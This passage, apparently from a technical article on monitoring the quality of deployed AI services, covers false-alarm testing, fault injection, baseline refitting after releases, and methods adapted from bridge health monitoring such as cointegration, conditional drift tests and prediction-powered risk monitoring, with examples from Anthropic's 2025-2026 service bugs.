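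An operator could record both metrics, but it is unclear from the logs whether a monitor would have identified the fault. Reads per edit were already falling in mid-February, before the first of the three changes. They had dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 from the first week of data to the second, so their normal variation may have been wide. In early March the user went from running at most three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, so a conditional model fitted to the earlier weeks would have had no reference data for that workload.

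Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, disputed part of the analysis. He said the setting that hid Claude's reasoning from users affected only the display. He also pointed to a February 9 change that let the model decide how long to think. That change fits the timing of the early decline better than the March change does, but timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

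Interruptions are also a poor signal for automated work, because someone has to be watching to interrupt. InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter who said that in automated pipelines a drop in quality goes unnoticed until three tasks later.

In another exchange, bcherny examined five transcripts from a user who had reported that the model made up facts. Telemetry showed that every request had asked for high reasoning effort, yet the turns with fabrications contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Monitoring the requested effort would have revealed nothing unusual, and the average length of reasoning could also have looked normal if the other turns were long enough. The share of turns with no reasoning would have been a better metric.

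## Testing the monitor and keeping its baseline current

An operator can test a monitor before anyone relies on it by running it on telemetry the service has already recorded. The operator can measure how often it raises false alarms during healthy weeks, and use faults of known size and date to check what it catches.

### False alarms in held-out weeks

The healthy weeks must be whole weeks used neither to fit the baseline nor to set the limits, but even several of them cannot confirm a strict limit. Four weeks give 672 hourly readings, so a limit that 0.1% of healthy readings cross should produce less than one false alarm. If the true rate were 0.3%, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing none. The operator should therefore also count crossings of looser limits, expecting about 34 for a 5% limit and 7 for a 1% limit.

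She should count false alarms separately for each range of conditions, such as weekdays and weekends, or low, medium and high numbers of users. In the invented service whose error rate varies three times as much at weekends, correcting only the mean gave false alarms in 7% of weekend hours. The overall rate was 2%, which would look like a small error in the limit.

### Injected faults

To measure how well the monitor detects faults, the operator adds one to the held-out telemetry and runs the monitor again. The crudest method is to add a fixed amount to one metric in every hour. If she has logs of individual requests, she can instead mark a random 1% of successful requests as failed and recalculate the hourly metrics, which also reproduces the counting noise. To imitate a fault that changes only a correlation, she can shuffle the retry-rate remainders among hours with similar conditions,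 which preserves their mean and variance but removes their correlation with the error rate.

If the real fault would make users retry or leave, the test has to change the request volume too. Otherwise the test gives the monitor healthy operating conditions that it would not have in a real incident, and the results overstate how well the monitor works.

The test faults should range from barely noticeable to severe. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used a range like this to test ways of detecting changes in language models in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They made 58 altered versions of each of five models, for instance by training them further on between one and 512 examples, and looked for the smallest change that each method caught reliably.

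A useful measure of a monitor is the smallest fault that has a 90% chance of raising an alarm within 24 hours. If the alarm limit is three standard deviations and the hours are independent, that fault is a shift of 1.67 standard deviations. In the invented service, this is a shift in the error rate of 0.33 points on weekdays and 1.0 points at weekends.

### Replaying past incidents

Injected faults cover only the failures the operator thought of, so she should also replay real incidents. She fits the model to data from before the incident, feeds in the recorded telemetry hour by hour, and measures how long after the fault began the monitor raises an alarm. For the misrouting bug that Anthropic described in 2025, she would measure from August 5, when the bug began, rather than August 29, when complaints jumped.

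The replay should treat each platform separately, because a monitor that caught the misrouting on one could easily have missed it on another where it was much rarer. Misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform that also offers the model.

Anthropic tested its automated code review on the original code changes behind its 2026 caching bug. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. Replaying past incidents can overstate how well a monitor works. An operator who added a metric because of an incident will catch that incident in a replay, so she should hold back at least one incident when designing the monitor. Past incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only faults that somebody noticed.

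### Comparison with simpler monitors

The full correction is worth its added complexity only if it detects faults better than both mean-only correction and a fixed limit on the unadjusted metric. A limit that is easier to cross always detects more, so the operator should first set the limits for all three methods to give the same overall false alarm rate. The table compares them this way on the invented service's error rate, with a false alarm rate of 1%, alarms only for high readings, and a bug that adds 0.6 points.

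| Method | False alarms, weekdays | False alarms, weekends | Detection, weekdays | Detection, weekends | Detection, all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 0% | 3.5% | 0% | 21% | 6% |
| Mean only | 0% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 21% | 6% |
| Mean and covariance | 1% | 1% | 75% | 9% | 56% |

Mean-only correction is barely better than the fixed limit here, because weekend variation determines both limits. The full correction is far better on weekdays but worse at weekends, when it detects somewhat fewer faults but also raises fewer false alarms. If the full correction brings no overall gain on a service's own data, the operator should keep the simpler method.

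### How many alarms to expect

If 0.1% of checks raise a false alarm, a service that checks 50 customer groups every hour will have about 36 false alarms in a 30-day month, or more than one a day, because it makes 50 × 24 × 30 = 36,000 checks.

Merging neighbouring alarm hours into one alert reduces this number. If the hour after a false alarm is also above the limit half the time, the 36 alarm hours form 18 runs, each producing one alert. Ignoring runs of a single hour leaves 9 alerts. An operator who wrongly assumed that hours were independent would expect this to leave only 0.04 a month, or one false alert in more than two years. Ignoring single-hour runs also delays real alarms. If a fault pushes half of all readings over the limit, the first crossing takes two hours on average, while two crossings in a row take six.

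Merging alarms from different customer groups helps only if the alarms have a common cause. If the groups are independent, the 36 alarms fall in about 35 different hours, so there is almost nothing to merge. One alert can replace dozens when a shared server slows down many groups at once. The alert should still list every affected group and metric, because a second fault may begin while engineers are working on the first.

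Accumulating evidence over time, as the MEWMA chart does, lets the operator raise the limits with less loss of detection. It does not in itself reduce false alarms, so fifty charts with an average run length of 720 hours still give 50 false alarms a month. To get only one a month across all 50 groups, she can allow one false alarm in 36,000 checks, which raises the limit for two normally distributed metrics from 13.8 to 21.0. A lasting fault with a squared distance of 4 brings single readings to only 6 on average, but brings the MEWMA statistic to 38 at κ = 0.2.

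That ninefold gain assumes that the hours are independent. If neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.75, the MEWMA limit has to be about four times as high, and the gain shrinks to about twofold. A year of data is also too short to confirm a run length of 36,000 hours.

Summing squared distances across groups can also reveal a fault too small to notice in any one group. Suppose a fault in shared software raises every group's average squared distance from 2 to 3. Over 50 independent groups, the average sum rises from 100 to 150. The 0.1% limit for the sum is 149, so the monitor would raise an alarm in about half of the faulty hours.

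### Refitting after a release

A monitor that passes these tests suits the service as it was when the operator recorded the data. Bridges also change, though rarely. *Systematic critical review of structural health monitoring under environmental and operational variability* (Rezazadeh, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Tamar suspension bridge in Britain, where extra stay cables and a new deck immediately invalidated the earlier baseline. According to *Adaptive SHM Methodology to Accommodate Ageing, Maintenance and Repair* (Kessler and Agrawal, 2007), such changes can raise false alarm rates over time, and retraining the software by hand is impractical and complicates certification.

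An AI service can get a new model, new prompts and new hardware within weeks, and its traffic also changes over the year. Refitting everything after each release is the simplest response, but the monitor can't be used during the refit, and refitting misses any fault that arrived with the release. With eight metrics, refitting a single covariance matrix takes about 360 hours, or 15 days. The Claude Code caching bug began with a release on March 26, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it 15 days later, on April 10. A 15-day reference period starting with that release would have contained only data affected by the bug.

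Keeping the old covariance matrix and refitting only the mean is much faster. If the release shifts each metric by the same amount under all conditions, a week of data is enough. With a correlation of 0.75 between neighbouring hours, 168 hours estimate a mean about as precisely as 24 independent hours would. Each new mean is accurate to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the average squared distance of a healthy hour rises by only 4%. But a bug that shifts the mean from the first day still becomes part of the baseline. The old matrix can also be wrong for the new model, for example if it writes shorter answers whose length varies less.

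The operator can let the new data take over gradually:

Σ = wS + (1 − w)Σ_old, where w = n/(n + k)

Here S is the covariance matrix of the new remainders, n is the number of independent hours it is estimated from, and k determines how long the old matrix outweighs the new data. With k = 100, the new data have about a third of the weight after one week and two thirds after four.

Engineers have studied similar ways of transferring data between bridges. In population-based SHM, as *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) explains, data from a structure with a long record help to model one with little data. Zhang and Liang (2025) reviewed 68 studies of such transfers in *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure*. The more common approach was to align the statistics of the two datasets, including their covariances in some methods. Typical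 transfer methods need enough data to estimate whole probability distributions, as Poole, Gardner and Dervilis (2023) note in *On statistic alignment for domain adaptation in structural health monitoring*. Aligning a few simple statistics needs less data, which would suit a service with a week-old model. However, aligning healthy data from the old structure with data from the new one assumes that the new one is also healthy.

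Gardner, Bull and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges for SHM from structural repairs*, tried to preserve knowledge of particular faults across a repair. Their method provisionally labels each new reading with the closest known state of the structure, measured by Mahalanobis distance. It then maps the old and new data into a common space where they have similar distributions. In tests on an aircraft wing, with inspection panels removed to simulate damage, it did better than conventional methods and earlier transfer methods. But it needs labelled examples of each fault, and few AI operators have more than a handful.

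### Running two versions side by side

An operator can avoid much of this by keeping the old version running and comparing the two on the same traffic. Traffic and user mix then affect both versions alike and cancel out in the difference. With 10,000 requests an hour for each version and an error rate of 2%, counting noise gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. A limit of three standard deviations is therefore 0.6 points, even at weekends, when the conditional monitor's limit has to be 1.8 points.

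An operator can test the new version alongside the old one in two ways. The first is to send it a copy of each request without showing users its answers. This doubles the computing power needed for that traffic, and the operator must prevent the copy from sending an email or placing an order a second time. It also can't show how users would react, so the operator would miss a rise in retries. The second is to give the new version to a small share of users, which takes little extra computing power but exposes those users to its faults. If the new version gets 500 of 10,000 requests each hour, the hourly difference between the versions has a standard deviation of 0.64 points. A bug that shifts the difference by 0.6 points can't be distinguished from noise in any one hour, but it is clear after a day, when the standard error has fallen to 0.13 points.

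Either comparison misses faults in components that both versions share, such as a router or a database. A short trial on little traffic can also miss faults that depend on heavy load or long sessions. Anthropic normally released changes to small groups first, but the three bugs of 2025 still reached its users. After the 2026 problems, the company promised longer trials and more gradual releases for any change that might make its models less capable.

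*AI Assurance* (2026) considers it riskiest to change the model and the prompt together, and recommends isolating the effect of each before testing the combination. Testing the combination matters because changes can interact, as when an instruction that made Claude Code's answers shorter harmed coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Testing all four combinations of old and new model and prompt would reveal such an effect, but requires twice as many tests as comparing two versions.

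### Fixed test prompts

Fixed test prompts also keep changes in the mix of users from affecting the comparison. Their cost depends on whether the test measures quality or only checks for change. Chauvin and colleagues mention a public project that ran a set of quality tests on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

Chauvin and colleagues tested models for changes by sending the single letter "x" and recording the log probabilities the models assigned to the most likely first tokens of the answer. These values fluctuate because a server processes requests in batches, so the method compares averages over many requests. In their benchmark, it ranked an altered model above an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a test of 100 algebra questions. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly testing for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $332.

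A four-month test of the method on 189 endpoints from ten providers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The two providers that replied to questions would not give details, so it is unclear how many of these changes were real or harmful.

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely. With output randomness set to its minimum, a tiny change in the model can make the endpoint go from giving a mix of the two answers to always giving the same one. In 23 days of daily tests, 8 of 53 endpoints changed in this way. The provider's public changelog supports one of these findings, since it records that the provider had replaced the model.

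Operators know about their own releases, but such tests could also reveal unintended changes, such as a compiler bug. The tests do not measure whether a change did any harm, so an alarm should trigger a quality test. They can also miss faults that affect few requests. If a router misdirects 0.8% of requests at random, 24 hourly prompts have only an 18% chance of including one of them. A one-letter prompt would never have triggered the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour's break.

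Prompts for quality tests have to match the product. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a travel assistant that, after an unannounced model update, sometimes ignores its instructions to recommend non-stop flights first. Detecting this requires test prompts about flights, which somebody has to update as the product changes.

### Slow deterioration

Frequent refitting can also make the baseline follow a slow decline in performance. Suppose the weekday error rate, which has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, rises by 0.02 points a week, and the operator refits the model every week to the last eight weeks of data. Those data are four to five weeks old on average, so the remainder averages at most 0.1 points, or half a standard deviation, for as long as the decline continues. After a year the error rate has risen by more than one point, and the monitor has raised no alarms beyond the usual false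 ones.

If the baseline from the first eight weeks were never updated, the average remainder would reach 0.6 points in week 34, and half of all weekday hours would then cross a limit of three standard deviations. Weekly averages would show the trend much sooner.

The two studies of language model endpoints used different baselines. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues compared each endpoint's last 24 hourly samples with the 24 before them, which works for sudden changes. If a provider moved its servers to a new model evenly over 20 days, each comparison would capture only about a twentieth of the change. In 2026 they compared every new sample with a fixed initial reference, so small steps could add up.

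Some SHM methods adapt their baselines automatically. Rezazadeh and colleagues describe a correction for strain gauges on bridges that removes long-term drift caused by temperature and other slow influences. If a bridge sagged equally slowly, the correction would probably remove part of the sag's effect on the readings too.

An operator can use both a current baseline, to detect sudden faults, and a frozen one, to detect slow decline. At each refit she compares the new m(z) and Σ(z) with the frozen ones at a fixed set of conditions, and records a reason for every difference she accepts. Ten increases of 0.1 points that each look harmless then show up as a rise of one point. The frozen baseline becomes less useful as users change, so it works best for test prompts, which stay the same. If the old model is still available, running it on a sample of today's requests shows whether the service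 has got worse or the requests harder.

### Conditions the monitor has never seen

When a growing service has more users than in any hour of its reference period, the fitted model still returns a mean and a covariance matrix, but they can be badly wrong. This probably happened on the Hamburg bridge in rare weather. In such cases, the monitor should return a third result, "undetermined", instead of "normal" or "alarm".

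A combination of conditions can be new even when each condition lies within its recorded range, so checking the ranges separately is not enough. For a kernel estimate, the effective number of hours depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so it can be high even when no reference hour is close to current conditions. Suppose the service now has 14,000 users, the bandwidth is 1,000 users, and the reference period contains 200 hours with about 9,000 users and none with more. Those 200 hours all have similar weights, so the effective number is about 200, even though each has only 0.000004 times the weight of an hour that matched current conditions exactly.

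The sum of these weights is a better guide. Here it is below 0.001, whereas 200 hours with exactly 14,000 users would give 200. For eight metrics, the operator could require a sum of about 360, which roughly matches the amount of data needed for one covariance matrix. The same check works for a random forest or an additive model because the check uses only the recorded conditions.

She can test the rule by leaving the busiest weeks out of the fit and checking that the monitor gives no verdict on them. She should report the share of hours without a verdict alongside the false alarm rate, because a monitor that seldom gives a verdict will also seldom give a false alarm. The limit on the total error rate and the fixed test prompts still work during those hours. Somebody should investigate any long stretch without a verdict, since a flood of automatic retries can also produce unfamiliar traffic.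 For the same reason, the new hours should enter the baseline only after somebody has checked that the service was healthy.

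## Other ways to tell harmless shifts from harmful ones

A conditional covariance monitor needs a record of the operating conditions, and its alarms don't show whether users were harmed. Other methods avoid one of these limitations, but each relies on its own assumptions.

### When nobody measured the conditions

Neumann and colleagues call a method "supervised" if it needs measured operating conditions and "unsupervised" if it doesn't. In machine learning, the words usually refer to whether a method needs labels, meaning the correct answers. Unsupervised methods use the pattern that the conditions leave in the metrics. If warm weather always lowers eight vibration frequencies in the same proportions, an engineer can recognise that pattern without a thermometer.

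One such method is the ordinary squared Mahalanobis distance, with a single mean and covariance matrix fitted to healthy data from all conditions. Deraemaeker and Worden (2018), in *A comparison of linear approaches to filter out environmental effects*, explain why it filters out much of the weather. The distance is a sum over the principal components, the uncorrelated combinations of the p metrics:

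d² = y₁²/λ₁ + … + yₚ²/λₚ

Here yⱼ is how far the reading lies from the mean along combination j, and λⱼ is the variance of that combination in the healthy data. Weather causes large variances in a few combinations, so dividing by those variances gives little weight to further changes of the same kind. Damage gets a lot of weight if it moves the readings along a combination that normally varies very little.

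Many engineers instead drop the leading components, such as those that account for 99.9% of the variance, and calculate the distance using the rest. Deraemaeker and Worden show that the two methods nearly agree when the variances fall sharply after the leading components. Factor analysis, which describes the metrics as a few hidden influences plus independent noise, removes almost the same combinations of metrics.

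All three methods can discard a fault that looks like a change in conditions. Suppose long prompts slow down two endpoints of an AI service. When prompts are one standard deviation longer than usual, endpoint A takes 30 milliseconds longer and endpoint B 40. Each endpoint's response time also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. The table shows the squared distance for two faults of the same size.

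| Fault | Ordinary distance | Leading component removed | Distance if prompt length is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30 ms slower, B 40 ms slower | 0.96 | 0 | 25 |
| A 40 ms slower, B 30 ms faster | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The monitor that lacks prompt lengths cannot distinguish the first fault from a run of long prompts. *Features for damage detection with insensitivity to environmental and operational variations* (Cross, Manson and colleagues, 2012) states the same condition for dropping components, that damage must not lie in their direction.

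Deraemaeker and Worden tested the methods on data from a 36 kg wooden laboratory bridge. The data include 1,880 healthy measurements from several days of changing temperature and humidity, followed by measurements with added masses of 23.5 to 193.7 grams to imitate damage. Temperature and humidity changed one of the bridge's natural frequencies about ten times as much as the masses did. The measurements with masses stood out clearly when they fitted the covariance matrix to all 1,880 healthy measurements, but when they fitted it to only the first 300 or 1,000, some later healthy measurements had distances as large as those with masses.

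Deraemaeker and Worden then fitted the matrix to a random 80% of the healthy measurements. Every reading with a mass crossed the alarm limit, and only one of the 376 held-out healthy readings did. This test was easier than live monitoring, because most held-out readings had close neighbours in the training data. The only healthy readings from a new period were the 23 taken after the masses came off. Their distance stayed slightly above the limit, at about the level of the smallest mass. Deraemaeker and Worden think the training data probably lacked some of the conditions at that time.

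The wooden bridge also had far more features than most AI services have metrics. The method detected the smallest mass with all 261 features, but not with 135 or 90. If an operator has five metrics, traffic, user mix and season may each affect a different combination of them, leaving only two combinations unaffected.

A single matrix also cannot represent a covariance that changes with the conditions. In the bridge trials, the ordinary distance gave many false alarms on KW51 in cold weather. The method that drops the first component failed to detect the sandbags on the concrete bridge in Hamburg in Neumann's 2026 comparison. Cross and colleagues add that an operator can never be sure the healthy data cover all conditions, and that a very broad definition of normal may hide damage.

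### Cointegration

Cointegration, a method from econometrics, suits metrics that drift together. In *Cointegration and SHM of Bridges*, Cross, Worden and colleagues define two or more drifting series as cointegrated if some weighted sum of them is stationary, meaning roughly that its average and spread stay the same over time. The weighted sum removes the trend that the series share.

For example, a service might grow from 10,000 to 20,000 requests an hour over a year, with about three tool calls per request. Both counts double, but

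tool calls − 3 × requests

stays near zero. A bug that makes the model repeat its tool calls would raise this number. A bug that sends every request twice would double both counts and leave the number near zero, so the monitor would miss it.

For more metrics, the operator can use the Johansen procedure to find the weights. It models each change in the metrics as a response to their current levels and recent changes, then ranks the possible weighted sums by how stationary they are. Each metric must drift, but its changes from one reading to the next must be stationary. Cross and colleagues advise testing each metric for this first. An error rate that rises every afternoon and falls every night may fail the test, so counts from a growing service are probably better candidates.

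Worden and Cross call cointegration arguably the state of the art for removing environmental effects in SHM, but note that the linear version fails when the shared trends are nonlinear (*On Engle-Granger Cointegration Using Treed Gaussian Processes*). Shi, Worden and Cross (2018) address this limitation with a version that switches between regimes (*A regime-switching cointegration approach for removing environmental and operational variations*). Their 2019 paper, *A cointegration approach for heteroscedastic data based on a time series decomposition*, deals with data whose variance changes with the seasons, which is part of the problem that Σ(z) solves when z is known.

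### Comparing whole distributions

A fault can change a metric's distribution without changing its mean or variance. Suppose response times normally cluster around 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second. After a fault, half of all requests take 2 seconds and half take 4. The mean and standard deviation are the same as before, so a monitor that tracks only means and covariances would miss the fault.

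In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) brought the idea of adjusting for operating conditions, which they call context, to tests of whole distributions in machine learning. In their example, a model classifies images of animals. A batch of night images may contain only wolves and owls without anything being wrong, but a batch of daytime images should not contain owls. Their two main requirements are that the detector should ignore any change in the data that a change in context explains and respond to any other change.

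Their test builds on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of data through the similarity of their members. A kernel k gives a pair of samples a high value if they are alike and a low value if they are not. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k within the reference data + average k within the current data − 2 × average k between the two.

If both sets come from the same distribution, samples resemble the other set as much as their own, and the result is close to zero. The conditional version calculates this discrepancy at a particular condition z, giving weight mainly to samples recorded under similar conditions. Call the result U(z). The test statistic is its average over n conditions held out from the current data:

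T = [U(z₁) + … + U(zₙ)] / n

Conditions that are common now therefore count most. To judge whether T is unusually large, the operator needs to know how it varies when only the conditions have changed. Cobb and Van Looveren estimate the probability that a sample with given conditions belongs to the current data, then reassign the labels "reference" and "current" with those probabilities. This preserves the legitimate difference in conditions, which shuffling the labels at random would destroy. The p-value is the share of reassignments that give a larger T than the original labels do.

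They compared the test with an ordinary MMD test and with one that first selects reference samples to match the current conditions. In simulations where only the conditions changed, the ordinary test raised far too many false alarms even when the range of conditions narrowed only slightly, while the conditional test kept to its intended false alarm rate. The conditional test also detected real changes more reliably than the matching method, especially when current conditions fell into two separate groups, because the matching method still compares samples across the groups.

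In an experiment with ImageNet photographs, the researchers used the model's predictions as the context. The conditional test kept to its intended false alarm rate when a batch contained only some of the six predicted classes, but the matching method did not. The conditional test was more sensitive than the ordinary one when only one or two classes had really changed, and the two did about equally well when three or more had.

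An operator can apply the test to individual requests, so she doesn't have to guess which summary a fault will affect. The test also detects changes in correlation. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) points out, in a study of e-commerce data, that tests of one metric at a time cannot do this. But an alarm doesn't identify the metric that changed, and the test needs reference data for every current condition. It also assumes that samples are independent once the conditions are known. Where a few clients send most of the requests, as at Alibaba, a harmless change at one client could look like strong evidence of a fault.

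Later work has moved toward continuous monitoring. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) describes a test that compares two datasets at one chosen condition. In a simulation where a system's dynamics suddenly changed, the test detected the change before its window of recent data had filled with readings from the new dynamics.

*What Changed?* (2026) divides each drift into a change in the inputs and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In one comparison the method had no false alarms and no misses, but needed 500 to 1,650 more samples to reach a decision. If each sample needs a label and the operator can label one an hour, the delay is three to ten weeks.

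### Measuring harm with a few labels

All the methods so far detect change, which may be harmless. Measuring harm directly requires someone to check whether answers are right, which is expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many automatic ones.

Suppose a language model acting as judge marks 6% of 1,500 answers as wrong. People check another 100 answers and find 9 wrong, of which the judge catches only 5, with no false accusations. The judge's rate is therefore four points too low, and the corrected estimate is

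6% + (9% − 5%) = 10%.

The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, but a good judge makes it more precise. Here the estimate's standard error is 2.1 points, compared with 2.9 for the 100 human labels alone. The full method also adjusts the judge's weight based on how well its earlier verdicts matched the human ones.

The monitor tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on that average exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times at once, so the operator can check it every hour without adding to the risk of a false alarm. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however the data change. In the main experiments, δ was 0.25. The labelled answers must be a random sample of each period's traffic, so user complaints would not qualify.

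In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled samples. An image classifier given increasingly noisy pictures exceeded the allowed error rate at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, a method using only the labelled samples did so at about step 800, and a method without labels never did. A small language model that began to receive harder questions exceeded the allowed error rate at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500 and the labelled-only method at about step 530. Using a better judge reduced the average time to alarm from 509 steps with a much smaller model to 450 with GPT-4.1.

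The improvement over human labels alone is modest, and both methods are slow partly because they average over all past data. Suppose a service has a 5% error rate for its first 1,000 hours and 15% after that, and the operator tolerates a rise of five percentage points in the average. The average since the start takes another 1,000 hours to reach 10%, so even a monitor with perfect information would take about six weeks to raise an alarm. The operator can restart the average every week, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

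Unlike a conditional monitor, this one counts harm even when a change in user mix explains it. In the two-language example, the total error rate rose from 2.8% to 5.2%, so with a tolerance of two percentage points, this monitor would eventually raise an alarm.

### Detecting failures without labels

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between plausible versions of a model as a sign that it is on unfamiliar ground. Their method, D3M, works in four steps:

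1. Train a classifier whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set.
2. Take a batch of healthy inputs and draw many alternative sets of predictions from those ranges. Record the largest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the model's own predictions.
3. Repeat this for many healthy batches to find out how much disagreement is normal.
4. Do the same for each new batch in deployment, and raise an alarm if the disagreement exceeds, say, 90% of the healthy values.

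The method needs labels only to train the model, and it doesn't need the training data during monitoring. The table compares its detection rate with that of Detectron, an earlier method that needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring. All the changes in the table harmed the classifier, and the nominal false alarm rate was 10%.

| Data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
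|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M's results on the heart disease records varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 inputs. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on other age groups, performance fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

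Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised two-class form of the method. For harmless changes, the false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level. The method detects harmful changes with high probability given enough inputs, but only if the plausible versions can disagree with the model more on the new data than on the old; otherwise, no amount of data is enough.

The proof also assumes that the right answer to each input stays the same. If a tax law changes, users may ask the same questions and get answers that are now wrong, with no more disagreement than usual. The compiler bug at Anthropic in 2025 affected the choice of the next token after the network had calculated its scores, so this kind of measure might have missed it too. The published tests cover classifiers, and applying the method to long written answers would require a new definition of disagreement.

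### Separating a new population from broken data

Many models depend on data from other systems, such as a customer's recent activity. When those data change, either the customers have changed or the pipeline delivering the data has broken. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that confusing the two leads to badly wrong estimates of performance.

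They used a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, users really became less active. In another, a failed database join set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Reweight old users to match new data | Match new data to old users and copy their labels |
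|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting works when the population has changed, and copying labels works when the pipeline has broken. When both happened, both methods did worse than assuming performance was unchanged.

The proposed solution is to recreate both changes on old data with known labels. The operator first uses the pipeline's logs to reproduce its faults, for instance by blanking the same share of records, and then reweights the old users to match the current population, using only data that the faults did not affect. Running the model on the resulting data estimates its current performance. Running it again with one fault removed shows how much fixing that fault would improve performance.

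The method needs labelled reference data that cover the current population, but no current labels. It has no formal guarantee. Identifying even some of the pipeline faults improves the estimates, and identifying more improves them further. Leest and colleagues tested the method with simulated faults in real datasets. With missing data in the streaming case, its average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. However, for the F1 score of a model predicting loan defaults, assuming no change was slightly better when data were missing.

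A 12-week example shows the method's value and its main weakness. Labels arrived after 37 days, and the researchers introduced five faults. In week 6, a failed join affected many users, but repairing it would have gained little. Correcting a payment table would have gained the most. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled from the week before, for reasons the available data didn't capture.

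An AI service that adds customer records or search results to its prompts has a similar pipeline. Its operator could blank the same share of search results in a set of old prompts with known good answers to measure how much a search failure harms answer quality.

### Choosing a method

The table matches each method to the data it needs. "Labels" means checked answers from the current period.

| Labels | Conditions measured? | Other data | Method | What it can miss |
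|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | One metric | Conditional mean and variance | Faults that affect only other metrics |
| None | Yes | Several metrics, long stable reference period | Conditional covariance | Harm that the conditions explain |
| None | No | Many metrics, healthy data from all conditions | Ordinary Mahalanobis distance, or leading components removed | Faults that look like a change in conditions |
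| None | No | Several metrics that drift together | Cointegration | Faults that follow the shared trend |
| None | Yes | Individual requests | Context-aware drift detection | Faults under conditions that are now rare |
| None | Not needed | A classifier's inputs and last layer | D3M | Changes in the right answers |
| None | Some user data and pipeline logs | Old data with labels | Counterfactual testing | Faults and population changes that nobody recorded |
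| A few, chosen at random | Not needed | Many answers marked by an automatic judge | Prediction-powered risk monitoring | Short faults after a long healthy run |

Conditional covariance is worth using when an operator has several metrics, measured conditions that a fault cannot change, and a long, stable reference period. With only one metric, the covariance matrix is just a variance, and a control chart whose limits depend on the conditions is enough. If the model is replaced every few weeks, the reference period is usually too short, and running the old and new versions side by side is a better test. If the spread and correlations of the metrics hardly change with the conditions, correcting only the means works as well and requires estimating far fewer numbers.

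Where the method fits, it can react within hours to faults that a small sample of labels would take days or weeks to confirm. An operator who can get some labels should still collect them at random, because telemetry can look normal while the answers are wrong.
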